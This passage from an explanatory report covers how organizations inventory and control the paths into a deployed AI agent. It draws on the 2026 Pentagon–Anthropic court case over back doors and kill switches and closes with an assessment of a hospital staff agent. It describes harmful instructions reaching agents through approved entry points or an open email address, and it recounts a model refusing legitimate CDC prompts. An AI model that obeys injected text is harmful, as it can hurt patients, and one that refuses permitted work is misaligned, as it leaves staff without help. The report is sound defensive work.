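| Supply a new version | Yes, after the Pentagon and cloud companies test it | Yes, though the hospital may be able to choose when to switch |
| Intervene during use | No; a monitor records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see | Automatic safeguards may intervene |
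| Read prompts | Anthropic cannot | Depends on the contract and who hosts the model |
| Restrict permitted uses | Through the contract only | Through the contract and the safeguards |

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic had to work with its partners to make the model suitable for the agency's work. A hospital could have the same trouble with questions about overdoses or dangerous infections, so its inventory should list the developer's safeguards as something that can change what the agent does, along with a contact who can fix them.

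### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Two US courts have considered how much this kind of influence matters. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted a term that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. On March 3, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

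In a four-page memo setting out the Pentagon's reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during military operations, and that the model might contain hidden biases or back doors. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working.

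Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch", and gave a California court evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The government did not rebut this evidence, and that was enough for the court. An assessor of a military system should still test the claim, for instance by checking whether the deployed model accepts any connection from the vendor.

The government then relied more on trust and on how hard models are to inspect. At the appeals court in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the kill switch, because the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) also reports that the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". At a California hearing in July, government lawyers called AI models "staggeringly enormous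 and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Lawfare describes the underlying worry as undisclosed guardrails built into the product.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. The law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing the government's views.

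On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law at issue covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that it does not require a bad motive. The majority responded to Anthropic's point about back doors by saying that the company shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that are never updated.

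Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" in this law means deliberate subversion through deception, which does not describe a company that openly enforces its contract. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticizes the majority for similar reasons and warns of uncertainty for other contractors. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

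Both rulings can stand because the two laws define the risk differently, but the definitions do not explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, while the appeals majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear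 the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

An assessor can use the facts of the case without taking a side. The California court considered whether Anthropic could access a model that was already running, while the appeals majority considered whether it could influence the next version. An inventory needs a separate entry for each of these paths. A customer can close the first by running the model where the vendor has no access. Closing the second would eventually leave the customer with an outdated model. The customer can still control when a new version goes live and test it first, although the tests will catch only the changes someone thought to test for.

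The inventory should also cover the influence vendors have through contracts. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of Anthropic's red lines. If a contract requires such a call, the vendor can hold up an operation without touching the software.

The Pentagon chose to remove Claude everywhere instead of investigating each use by each of its main contractors. The appeals court majority accepted that this investigation would have caused delay, expense and uncertainty. An organization that already has a record of every access path could make a narrower decision much faster if it stopped trusting a vendor.

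### Inventory, enforced entry points or limits

An organization with a fixed budget has to decide whether to spend it on completing the inventory, closing all but a few entry points, or limiting what the agent can do.

The Drift theft is a good argument for a complete inventory, because customers needed to know quickly which systems the vendor held tokens for. A record is also the only way to know whom to ask before closing a path. But nobody can prove that an inventory is complete, it soon goes out of date, and it can list many outside writers only by class.

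If the hospital enforces a small set of entry points, it doesn't have to find every undeclared program, because those programs stop working. Enforcement also lets an assessor test the hospital's claim. But harmful text can still arrive through an approved entry point, and one forgotten entry point can defeat the whole arrangement, as ServiceNow's older interface did.

Limits on the agent's actions work even against instructors the organization doesn't know about, and they reduce the damage from the model's own mistakes. If the ordering system rejects every unsigned medicine order, it doesn't matter who persuaded the agent to submit one. However, an agent can still do harm within its limits. If it is allowed to move 50 appointments a night, it can move the wrong 50. Tighter limits make the agent less useful and may stop it at a bad moment. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting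 of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

In a high-stakes deployment, the organization should first limit what the AI system can do, because limits protect even against access paths that no search has found. It should enforce these limits in its own systems, not through the prompt or the vendor's model, so that it decides when they apply. It should then add enforced entry points for tools that could still do serious harm within those limits.

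The organization should insist on a complete list only of those who can change standing instructions, limits or access rules. That group is usually small enough to list, and any one of its members could undo the other protections. For everyone else, it is enough to list the classes of writers and give an honest estimate of how complete that list is.

### A verdict on the hospital agent

Suppose the hospital claims in December 2026 that it controls every path into its staff agent. The assessor divides this into claims that evidence can settle, and runs the missing tests on a copy of the systems with invented patients:

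| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The inventory lists every working path | 90 known paths; an estimated total of 119, with a range of 97 to 141 | Rejected |
| The hospital knows who can edit the system prompt | 28 people identified; vendor's staff not counted | Rejected |
| No unregistered program can change an appointment | The service account's old key still works directly | Rejected |
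| No order takes effect without a clinician's signature | The ordering system refused every unsigned order | Accepted |
| The transcription service no longer has access | The hospital's log shows its test request and the refusal | Accepted for that token |

Estimated coverage is about 76%, with a range of roughly 64% to 93%. This is too low to call complete, but it wouldn't by itself justify switching off the agent. Whether the missing paths could lead to serious harm matters more.

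The signature test is the most important result. The agent's system prompt says a clinician must sign every order, but anyone able to edit the prompt could remove that rule. Because the ordering system also enforces the rule, the agent can keep drafting orders even though the hospital doesn't know everyone who can instruct it, as long as clinicians read what they sign.

Appointments have no such protection. The hospital should cancel the service account's old key and restrict the account to patients on a ward, with a nightly maximum. Staff should do the overnight rebooking by hand until a direct call fails.

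The agent's email address is the most urgent problem because anyone can write to it and the agent answers questions about patients. The hospital should turn the address off the same day and check the logs for messages from outside.

The assessor should therefore reject the claim of completeness and approve the agent for a narrower job. The agent can answer questions from logged-in staff and draft orders for clinicians to sign. It should not change appointments until the hospital has fixed the service account. The vendor also has to say how many of its staff can edit the prompt, and its support token should be on only while the hospital has an open support request. If the vendor refuses, the hospital should move the prompt to a store that the vendor can't write to, or find another vendor.
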